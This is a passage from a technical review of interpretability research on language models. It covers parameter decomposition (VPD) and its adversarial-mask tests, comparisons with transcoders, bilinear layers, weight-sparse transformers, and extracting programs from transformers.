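The developers explain the need for strict tests with a more extreme version of the example of ten unrelated networks. For every training text x, one could invent a small set of weights θ_x that gives the same output on x as the original model, and mark it as important only for x. A final component is again added so that all the components sum to the model's real weights.

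The decomposition is a lookup table of the training data. Anyone could construct it without looking inside the model, and it would be useless on new text. Yet it perfectly passes a test that removes all the unimportant components at once.

The lookup table fails the test if it allows any combination of removals, because keeping another text's θ_y alongside θ_x adds unrelated weights and ruins the output on x. Keeping a real mechanism that x doesn't use wouldn't change that output.

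This requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If the parts S₁ explain the output on x₁, and the parts S₂ explain the output on x₂, then the two sets together should explain both:

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ and S₂), and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ and S₂).

Without this property, a researcher could explain a million texts one at a time and still have no explanation of the model.

Feature splitting is a milder form of the same problem. Take the layer that copies two numbers, and suppose that both numbers vary freely. A decomposition could have a separate part for every direction the input might take. For a direction v of length 1, the matrix vvᵀ copies any input along v exactly, so each input seems to need only one part. The input (1, 0), for example, has a part that outputs (1, 0). But if the part for the 45° direction is also switched on, it adds

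½[1 1; 1 1] applied to (1, 0) = (½, ½),

and the layer outputs (1½, ½), which is too long and points the wrong way. A mask that leaves unneeded parts switched on will therefore expose the split.

### Searching for the worst ablation

Random masks can miss serious problems because many errors cancel on average. Suppose a model has 100 unimportant subcomponents. On one token, 50 each raise an answer's score by 0.1 and the other 50 each lower it by 0.1. A random mask typically shifts the score by about 0.3, but removing only the 50 that lower it raises it by 5. When the developers trained a decomposition with random masks alone, they could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

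VPD looks for such masks by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting them to increase the difference between the masked model's predictions and the original's. A subcomponent's predicted importance limits how far the masks can weaken it. To save compute, training makes three adjustments per step and carries the masks over to the next batch of text. For evaluation, the search starts afresh and runs for longer.

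A completely free search would be too strict, because in a model with superposition, circuits that a token doesn't use can still produce a little random interference. If the 100 effects above are this kind of interference, their signs will vary from one token to the next, and a mask that shifts the score by 5 on one token will usually shift it by less than 1 on another. But if the same 50 subcomponents raise the score on many tokens, the decomposition has a systematic flaw, and removing the other 50 would change the model's behaviour. Evaluation therefore applies the same mask to every text in the batch, which makes random interference hard to exploit.

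### Penalising frequent use

Restricting subcomponents to rank one doesn't guarantee that each has a single job. If two unrelated circuits write to the same direction u but read from different directions, a and b, their sum is still rank one:

uaᵀ + ubᵀ = u(a + b)ᵀ.

SPD's training doesn't favour separating two mechanisms that are never active together, because the total importance is the same either way. VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is important. For a fully important subcomponent, the penalty is proportional to n·log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of tokens in the batch on which it is important. A merged subcomponent used on 8 tokens gives 8·log₂9 ≈ 25.4, while two separate subcomponents, each used on 4 tokens, give a total of 2 × 4·log₂5 ≈ 18.6, so training now favours the split.

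The developers justify the logarithm partly by description length, since a subcomponent that affects more tokens has to be stored more precisely to keep the total error low. But they found the formula mostly by trial and error. They say the field lacks a principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and that they have no reason to think their formula is the best. It also doesn't always work, since one subcomponent in the final decomposition responds to female names and texts about women, but also to various other contexts, many of them apparently scientific.

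### A four-layer model in 10,000 pieces

The developers trained the target model themselves on the Pile, a large public collection of text. The model has four layers with six attention heads each. They decomposed its 24 attention and feedforward matrices, which contain about 28 million of its 67 million weights. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions.

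VPD used 9,972 of its 38,912 available subcomponents. On average, 205 of those used (2.1%) were important at each token position.

The full list of pieces isn't shorter than the original weights. Each piece takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers to write down, so all the pieces in use take between 15 and 38 million. The description is much shorter for a single token, where the 205 important pieces take fewer than 800,000 numbers. However, predicting which pieces are important requires a large network. Judging by its published dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

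The table shows how well the model predicts text under different masks. A lower loss means better predictions. "Compute recovered" is the share of its training that the original model had completed when its loss matched the masked model's. A figure of 10% means the masked model predicts text only as well as the original did a tenth of the way through training.

| What stays in the weights | Loss | Compute recovered |
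|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important subcomponents, plus random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

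Keeping only the important subcomponents raises the loss by 0.23, so the model gives the correct token about a fifth less probability (as a geometric average). This increase cancels the benefit of almost 90% of the training. The model does better when random fractions of the unimportant subcomponents stay in, so together they contribute something, even though VPD treats each of them as dispensable.

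The developers know of only one comparable figure for another method. When researchers replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features, the recovery was 10%. VPD recovers a similar share with every layer decomposed, but the two models are so different that the comparison is only rough.

The adversarial test gives much worse results. The table shows the KL divergence between the original and masked models' predictions, which is zero if the predictions are identical.

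| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. At 320 steps, the masked model is therefore confidently wrong, although the search has weakened only subcomponents that VPD classifies as unimportant.

The developers reply that they aren't aiming for complete robustness, because a long enough search will exploit harmless interference. They suggest asking whether anyone who studies or edits the model is likely to run into one of the damaging combinations. They also expect that decompositions can be made much more robust, but say they don't know how robust one must be before explanations of single texts can be combined. The test has to rule out decompositions that work like the lookup table, so the result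 leaves real doubt about whether the 205 subcomponents for a token fully explain the model's prediction.

### Comparison with transcoders

One experiment compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder. A per-layer transcoder imitates one feedforward layer, while the units of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers at once. The experiment replaced all four feedforward layers with each method's reconstruction and measured how much the loss increased.

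When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD had the smallest increase for a given number of active parts. This held when counting parts per matrix, when adjusting for the number of layers and matrices involved, and when counting the numbers in all the active parts. However, the comparison favours VPD because it trains on the model's final predictions, whereas transcoders normally train on each layer's output.

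The developers therefore trained new transcoders on the final predictions as well. They could give each transcoder the original model's activations as input, or activations that already contained the errors of the transcoders before it. These are the increases in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD:

| | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
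| Transcoders trained on original activations | As low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD no longer has a clear lead, and transcoders can beat it under the conditions they were trained for, but they do very badly under the other conditions. A faithful copy of a layer should work in both cases, so the developers conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors. VPD's stability is expected, because its parts add up to the original weights and run through the original nonlinearities, but it is still an advantage for someone who wants to know how the original layer works.

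The developers also tested how easy the parts are to interpret. They showed a language model several texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders and better than those trained on final predictions, but only when the developers ignored importances below 0.1.

### Adding capacity without splitting features

A method that splits features will use more parts when it is given more. VPD was run with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, and each run used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, with about the same sparsity and accuracy. This count is lower than the earlier one because it leaves out subcomponents that activate less than once in a million tokens. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their units whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

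This is good evidence that the number of parts depends on the model and the training settings, not just on the capacity someone chose. The runs may still have found different parts, even though the number was steady.

A second test measured how often features had split. Two parts counted as a match if they wrote to directions with a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of the units had more than one match in the larger one. For the smallest and largest VPD runs, the figure was only 2.7%. This is weaker evidence than the steady count, because VPD runs resemble one another so little that many subcomponents may have had no match at all, which would also keep the figure low.

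### Attention to the previous token

Many language models have an attention head that mostly attends to the previous token. In this model, that head is one of six in layer 1 and gives the previous token about 60% of its attention. Several other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens, so the behaviour is spread across multiple heads.

VPD can describe it because an attention score depends on a query matrix and a key matrix, and both are now sums of rank-one pieces. Suppose query piece c reads direction v_c and writes u_c, while key piece d reads t_d and writes s_d. The score between tokens x and y is then

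Σ_c Σ_d (v_c·x)(u_c·s_d)(t_d·y),

apart from the remainders. Each term shows how much one pair of pieces contributes. The middle factor differs between heads, and it also depends on the distance between the tokens, because the model rotates queries and keys according to their position. Layer 1 uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which makes 720 pairs.

Query piece 316 and key piece 329 stand out as a pair, and are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. In several heads, their interaction is strong for nearby tokens and weak or negative for distant ones. Removing query piece 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect on the average attention pattern.

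The heads seem to read mostly different information from the recent tokens, perhaps because each head can carry only a limited amount. The evidence is weak, since the overlap between heads was close to chance.

Query piece 316 also pairs with key piece 119, which is important on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. The two behaviours have different key pieces but share a query piece, so removing piece 316 could not disable just one of them.

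Pieces that are important on almost every token also point to a limit of the method. If two circuits in a layer are always used together, no pattern of importance can show where one ends and the other begins. VPD's developers acknowledge that it would struggle with many such circuits. In theory, it should separate circuits that are sometimes used apart, because doing so reduces the training loss, but they don't know how well this works in practice when the circuits are active most of the time. Failing to separate them would be a serious gap if a model's most important computations run on most tokens.

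### Closing a bracket

The developers also traced how the model completes particular texts. Given "< u , v", it predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. To find the subcomponents responsible, they took the ones important for the text and searched for the smallest set that still gave this prediction.

They searched in two ways. The first search only required the set to produce the prediction with all other subcomponents removed, and 14 subcomponents were enough. The second also required the prediction to stay the same when random and adversarial masks were applied to the other subcomponents, which increased the set to 158. The set of 14 failed completely under adversarial masks.

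The larger set suggests roughly the following process:

1. In layer 1, the position of "v" attends to "<", partly through the general previous-token behaviour and partly through the attention to boundaries in the text.
2. This information helps to trigger a more specific query in layer 2, which looks for an opening bracket or a similar symbol.
3. Layer 2 copies details of the opening symbol to the position of "v".
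4. Feedforward subcomponents in layers 2 and 3 raise the score of ">".

Removing the two most influential feedforward subcomponents from the original model cut the probability of ">" to 0.046. The model then gave more probability to other closing symbols, as if it still detected an open bracket but not its type. Removing the layer 2 attention subcomponents at "v" had a similar effect.

An experiment on layer 1 shows why the choice of test matters. Removing its attention output subcomponents at "v" from the original model cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. When the developers removed them from the 158-part set, with everything outside the set also removed, the probability stayed close to 1. This test alone would suggest that layer 1 attention was unnecessary. Under adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the result for the original model.

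In another example, the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" with a probability of 0.586. With only six subcomponents, the probability rises to 0.895. The developers treat a score above the original model's as a warning sign, because the small set leaves out parts that would support other answers. Adversarial masks reduced the probability to less than 0.0005 for this set and to 0.443 for a set of 150 subcomponents. Even the larger set seems to miss part of the computation.

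The near-disjoint GPT-2 circuits that Chen and colleagues found also passed a test with everything else set to zero. Some rival circuits like these may be parts of one larger computation. But a search on a single text can exploit interference specific to that text, so some of the 158 subcomponents may not matter much. The developers tried to limit this by letting the adversary alter only subcomponents that were already important for the text.

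They call the resulting diagrams attribution graphs and distinguish them from computational graphs. An arrow in an attribution graph is a gradient-based estimate of how strongly one subcomponent affects another on this text. It doesn't give the function that turns the first one's activation into the second's, so calculating the output still requires running the model. Like APD's attributions, the estimates can be too low for attention heads that focus on one token.

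A full account would have to describe how subcomponents interact at the nonlinearities. The developers roughly measured how often pairs of subcomponents strongly affect the same neurons at the same time. Many of the strong interactions were between subcomponents of the same group, or involved a few subcomponents that interact with nearly all the others. The developers find this encouraging but far from conclusive.

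### Editing predictions by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. The developers tested this by trying to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Changing how the model handles all colons would also affect other text, because most colons don't begin emoticons.

The researchers found six subcomponents in one layer 2 matrix that respond mainly to the first characters of emoticons. They replaced the writing direction of one subcomponent with the direction that raises the score of "o", and left its reading direction unchanged. The edit needed no training and worked as intended, though it had some side effects on other text.

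For comparison, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. They trained this addition to make the model predict "o" after the same characters while changing the surrounding predictions as little as possible.

| LoRA training examples | Side effects within 20 tokens | Side effects across all other text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Smaller than the hand edit's | Larger than the hand edit's |
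| 947 | Smaller than the hand edit's | Smaller than the hand edit's |

With enough examples, ordinary fine-tuning was better on both measures, and Goodfire's *Paper Summary* acknowledges this. The developers say they picked this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, and that this was the first editing technique they tried. The experiment shows that one subcomponent can have a predictable effect, but not that most do.

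A later Goodfire post, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, describes an attempt to remove the same model's ability to predict German by training a single number, the strength of one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. Training on four tokens of German text was enough to reduce the model's German predictions to chance level, while raising its loss on English by less than 0.1. LoRA needed 32 tokens. The post calls this cheating in a sense, because the decomposition and its labels had already used plenty of German text.

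The side effects were more informative. By mistake, the training objective required preserving English but not other languages. LoRA badly damaged French, Spanish and Italian, as did an earlier attempt that adjusted 16 subcomponents. Most of the 16 had labels about foreign languages in general, so the experimenter switched to the one labelled German. Adjusting that one left French and Spanish almost untouched but damaged Italian. A closer look suggested that the label was wrong and the subcomponent wasn't purely German.

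The best result came from reversing the subcomponent's sign. VPD only trains the model to tolerate full or partial removal, so there is no particular reason to expect a reversal to have few side effects. When a reader asked whether a sparse autoencoder could have done as well, the experimenter had not tested this, but replied that a sparse autoencoder's directions don't correspond to changes in the weights, so there is no obvious equivalent edit. The result is evidence that this subcomponent is useful, but not that VPD is better for editing than other interpretability methods.

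### Different runs find different parts

Training of the subcomponents starts from random values, so the developers repeated the decomposition with five random seeds and compared the results. For every subcomponent in one run, they found the most similar one in another run, then averaged the cosine similarities. A score of 1 would mean that every subcomponent had an exact match.

| Parts compared | Average best match |
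|---|---|
| VPD writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD reading directions | 0.52 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Groups of VPD subcomponents | 0.32 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents before training | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |

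Whole subcomponents score lower than single directions because both directions have to match. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their reading and writing directions, so if each direction scores 0.5, the subcomponent scores 0.25.

The scores are well above those of untrained subcomponents, so the runs have something in common. But most of the parts differed between runs, even though the model's weights and the method were the same each time. This is direct evidence that knowing the weights isn't enough to determine a single account of the mechanism, at least with the current version of VPD.

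Some of the differences could be harmless, because subcomponents that always work together can be divided up in many ways, like the two pieces of the identity matrix in the toy model. But if this were the main cause, the groups should match much better than the single subcomponents, and they score only 0.32. The score may be low partly because the developers did not tune the grouping method carefully.

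They aren't sure how much consistency to expect. They think a network may have many equally good and faithful decompositions, and that faithfulness matters more than getting the same parts each time. That may be right, but it means giving up the idea of a single correct set of parts. It also makes the adversarial test more important, and the decomposition passes that test only when the search is short.

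### Grouping, cost and larger models

A mechanism may need several subcomponents in different matrices, so VPD includes a way to group them. It joins subcomponents that tend to be important on the same tokens if joining them shortens the overall description. However, it can't detect a mechanism that uses one subcomponent at one token and another at a later token. The developers rarely used the groups in their analyses because single subcomponents were usually easy enough to interpret.

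In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ten ways of measuring which subcomponents belong together, three of which use shared importance. On 20 decompositions of toy models with known mechanisms, the best of these three scored 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Mayner had expected the best score to come from comparing how subcomponents affect the output, but that method scored about zero. On a separate set of 27 artificial decompositions, though, it scored 0.36 and shared importance scored about zero.

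The 67-million-parameter model has no known mechanisms to compare with, so Mayner tested how well groups preserved its predictions. Grouping by shared importance beat two more elaborate methods based on gradients. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the groups based on shared importance restored 99.9% of the lost score for "her", while the other methods' groups restored almost none. This supports the existing approach over those two alternatives, but a group can preserve a prediction without being a natural unit of the model.

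The main obstacle to using parameter decomposition on larger models is the compute it requires. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey propose decomposing only the parts that handle chosen inputs, which can range from a single prompt to a large subtask. One large catch-all component handles everything else. They report that this recovers reproducible circuits in language models trained on the Pile, and they extracted a smaller model that handles only CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. The catch-all component remains unexplained, so the method helps to study selected behaviours but doesn't lead to a complete specification of the model.

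Goodfire published the German experiment and hosts Mayner's report, and Sharkey helped to develop VPD, so none of these is an independent replication. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies a different form of parameter decomposition to three larger models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b, the last of which is about 120 times the size of the model in the VPD study. The researchers trained the decomposition on two billion tokens, with 24,576 components for GPT-2 small and 36,864 for each of the others, and an average of 32 active at a time. They also trained VPD for comparison. In feedforward layers, their method can predict a component's importance from either the layer's input or its output. This choice changes how the component's role is interpreted, and the researchers did not systematically investigate which option is better.

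## Networks built so that their weights can be read

Researchers can make a network's weights easier to read by choosing a different architecture or training method, whereas parameter decomposition looks for better ways to divide an existing network into parts. Changing the network usually lowers its accuracy, increases the compute it needs, or both.

### Layers that multiply

The ReLU is one reason the weights of an ordinary feedforward layer are hard to read. In ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the effect of x₁ depends on whether x₂ is large enough to switch the neuron on, and a layer may combine thousands of such switches. A bilinear layer has no switches, because each neuron simply multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, and each output is a weighted sum of these products.

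Without biases, every output is therefore a sum of terms such as 3x₁x₂ or −x₁². One can write any such function as xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix that records how strongly each pair of inputs interacts. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, read Q through its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions along which the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips a vector. If the eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … have length 1 and eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, then

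xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Take a layer with two inputs and one neuron, whose two sums are just x₁ and x₂. The output is x₁x₂, so Q = [0 ½; ½ 0]. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½, which gives

x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

If only one input is 1, the two terms cancel. If both are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. The layer works as an "and" gate, and a reader can see this from the weights without running the layer on data.

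The function determines Q, so Q doesn't depend on how training distributed the computation among neurons. The eigenvectors are also unique, unless two eigenvalues are equal. In x₁² + x₂², both eigenvalues are 1, so any two perpendicular directions can serve as the eigenvectors, as in the polynomial network with the same output.

Eigenvectors also have to be perpendicular, but the directions a network uses may not be. Suppose a layer computes x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)², with one neuron for each square. The neurons' input weights are (1, 0) and (1, 1), but the eigenvectors are roughly (0.85, 0.53) and (0.53, −0.85). Pearce and colleagues expect this mismatch to be a problem when many eigenvalues are large.

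### Digits and negations

They first trained networks with one bilinear layer to classify handwritten digits. For each digit, they calculated Q for its score and drew the eigenvectors as images. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom of the digit. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), reports that keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than 1%. The top eigenvectors were also much the same in separately trained networks, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

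Training affected how readable the eigenvectors were. Networks trained on clean images had large weights on pixels near the edge, where digits rarely have ink. Pearce and colleagues used these weights to design, by hand, a faint pattern that made such a network misclassify digits. Adding random noise to the training images removed these edge weights and made the eigenvectors look more like pen strokes. In the earlier paper, networks trained with noise and a penalty on large weights were as accurate as networks trained with neither.

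Language models were harder because a deep network's middle layers have no obvious outputs to explain, such as "the score for 5". Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features as the inputs and outputs of a layer. In a six-layer model, they found a feature that raises the scores of words like "good" and "safe" after "not" or "never". It depends on the product of two kinds of input, negation and negative sentiment, much as in the x₁x₂ example. The eigenvalues also resemble that example, with one large positive value (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). An approximation using only the two corresponding eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation, or 0.76 counting only the cases where the feature was active.

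They say that they cherry-picked this circuit, but two eigenvectors also approximated most other features well, with correlations above 0.75. These results depend on data as well as weights, because the sparse autoencoder is trained on data. They also depend heavily on which autoencoder is used. In a 16-layer model, training one for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although standard measures of its quality barely changed.

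Bilinear layers made performance only slightly worse. On a collection of children's stories, a bilinear language model reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for the same model with SwiGLU, a nonlinearity common in current language models. When both had the same training time instead of the same amount of data, the gap shrank to 0.001. Pearce and colleagues also gradually removed the nonlinearity from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. After 400 million tokens of further training, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept the nonlinearity.

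Depth is a bigger obstacle, because in a network with several bilinear layers, every eigenvector in the last layer has its own set of eigenvectors in the layer before. With 300 eigenvectors in each set, each output has 90,000 after two layers and 27 million after three. The method doesn't cover attention layers.

### Forcing most weights to zero

A weight of zero needs no explanation, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models at OpenAI in which almost all the weights are zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. Each neuron then has so few connections that the model can't easily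 spread a concept across many neurons.

The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a string that opened with a double quotation mark should close with a double or a single one. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still gave the right answer with about 86% probability (a loss of 0.15). The search learned an on-off switch for every neuron, attention channel, and point where a layer reads from or writes to the model's main stream of activations, and fixed anything switched off at its average activation.

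Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one trained without the restriction) with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit from the sparse model made the model much worse at that circuit's task.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 of these units and nine connections:

1. In the first feedforward layer, one neuron becomes active on any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
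2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to decide where to attend, so the final token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value to the final token, where its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task. They are less hopeful about their other examples. The circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two has six main channels with 283 connections. The parts of it they left out of their description have another 1,217.

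The bracket circuit provided the best test of the method. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for "open bracket" over the tokens so far. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the circuit should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model, with nothing removed, made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

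### The price of sparsity

For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both. But Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights don't form. Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. In an online comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the team calls having to train special models a downside that they accept because the circuits are so clean.

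In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited how many neurons are active instead of restricting the weights, which takes less compute. Each feedforward layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active ones can affect any given token. The researchers had a language model describe what activates a neuron and then use the description to predict when the neuron would be active. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. They estimate that reducing the active neurons from 64 to eight without raising the loss requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide. Their model has five layers and was trained on children's stories, so it's unclear whether the estimate holds for larger models.

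### Small circuits can mislead

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the OpenAI experiments on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, but only some of them did on the third. The circuit search could also find circuits that the model doesn't use.

One test treated "is" as the correct answer after a man's name and "when" as the correct answer after a woman's name. No model would have learned this rule, yet a circuit of about 30 units followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten units.

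Another task used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. In these sentences, a circuit can get the right answer by matching the pronoun to the first name's gender or by choosing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model got 81% of same-gender sentences right, but many of the circuits got nearly all of them wrong.

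Part of the trouble is that removing most of a model changes how the rest behaves. For example, transformers rescale their activations to a standard size, so a circuit that contributes only slightly to the right answer can have a large effect once everything else is gone. When Drori kept the scale from the full model, the circuits became much larger. Similarly, VPD's 14-part circuit for closing a bracket failed as soon as other parts of the model were partly switched on.

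Drori set removed units to zero and thinks that replacing them with their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits. He blames the search method and doesn't think the results count against sparse training. The prediction about long lists is stronger evidence than a small circuit, because Gao and colleagues tested it on the full model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without using circuits or tasks. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short Python function to predict where the weight matters, for example by checking whether the current word is *import* or *from*. The function passed if it applied to at most half of all positions, restoring the weight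 only at those positions undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only at the other positions undid at most 25%.

On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models reliably passed. In the fairest comparison, between two of Drori's models with the same architecture and training data, the figure was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Some of this gap may arise because a single weight in a dense model has a tiny effect that is hard to measure. The functions also describe only when a weight matters, which is much less informative than a description of what it computes.

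### Transformers that turn into programs

An alternative to making weights sparse is to restrict a transformer until it is equivalent to ordinary computer code. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) describes such a transformer, which keeps information in separate named variables. An attention head can only follow a matching rule, such as "find the positions with the same symbol as this one", and then copy or add up what it finds. The feedforward layers are lookup tables. During training, a head can use a mixture of variables, which gradually narrows to a single one. A program then converts the trained transformer into Python.

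Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, tested this design on nine small tasks. Inputs had at most seven symbols for the counting tasks, 15 brackets for the bracket tasks and two numbers of one or two digits for addition. Earlier studies had counted how many symbols of the output were correct. Lee and colleagues also counted how many whole answers were. These are some of the results for the best models:

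| Task | Correct symbols | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 100% | 100% |
| Sort a list | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse a list | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| List symbols from most to least common | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Add two numbers | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Better training examples and other changes raised the figure for addition to 76.3%. Even after such improvements, some inputs still gave wrong answers on six of the nine tasks. Narrowing the choices can itself make a model much less accurate. At one point in training, an addition model was right 90.5% of the time, but the program extracted from it then was right only 14.2% of the time.

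Reading the code helped explain some errors. One counting program output "six" for seven copies of the symbol 4. Its code counted to seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had needed a seven. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained the model five times. All five new models were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs.

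A program can be hard to understand even when every line is readable. The one that lists symbols by frequency has more than 2,000 lines of Python and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could trace why it got a particular answer wrong, but they could not work out its whole algorithm.

### Decompiling ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small transformers they had trained in the normal way. RASP is a programming language whose basic operations resemble those of a transformer. The method first rewrites the whole network as a program, with a separate variable for every path information can take. It then deletes lines that don't affect the output and, where it can, replaces learned matrices with simple operations such as "select the previous position".

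One program for finding the most common character in a string had 16,201,616 lines in its first version and three in its final version. The final version averages the characters seen so far, which for "abb" gives ⅓ for a and ⅔ for b, and uses these fractions as the scores.

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a program as a success if it matched the model's whole output on at least 90% of inputs.

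| | Tasks | Successfully decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, model works on longer inputs | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic tasks, model fails on longer inputs | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, model works on longer inputs | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, model fails on longer inputs | 3 | 0 |

They take this as evidence that models which generalise to longer inputs often contain short programs, while the others rely on something messier. But a failure to find a program may also reflect a limitation of the method. For example, the method worked on models that had learned to match brackets nested up to two, four or 12 deep, but failed at a depth of three because it could not simplify the model's rescaling step. Huang and colleagues think a short program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, though one might describe how it does a particular task.

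### What carries over to ordinary models

These experiments suggest that readability depends on architecture and training as well as on what a network computes. Korznikov and colleagues tested this directly by training an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of their sparse layers. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. Someone who saw only the dense layer might have concluded that its computation had no simple parts, even though a layer with much more readable neurons does nearly the same thing.

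Even if the dense layer contains those readable parts, common methods may recover them only roughly. Korznikov and colleagues tested two such methods on the sparse model, whose neurons are known. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one of its layers, and gave each exactly the right number of units. The average similarity between the true output directions and their closest matches was 0.47 for the sparse autoencoder and 0.71 for the transcoder, where 1 would be perfect.

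Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at every layer. Predictions had to stay accurate when the computation started in one model and finished in the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

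Both models had only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary. The experiments show that the dense model uses information about quotation marks at that layer, but not that it processes the information through the same steps as the sparse model, which had been trained to agree with it.

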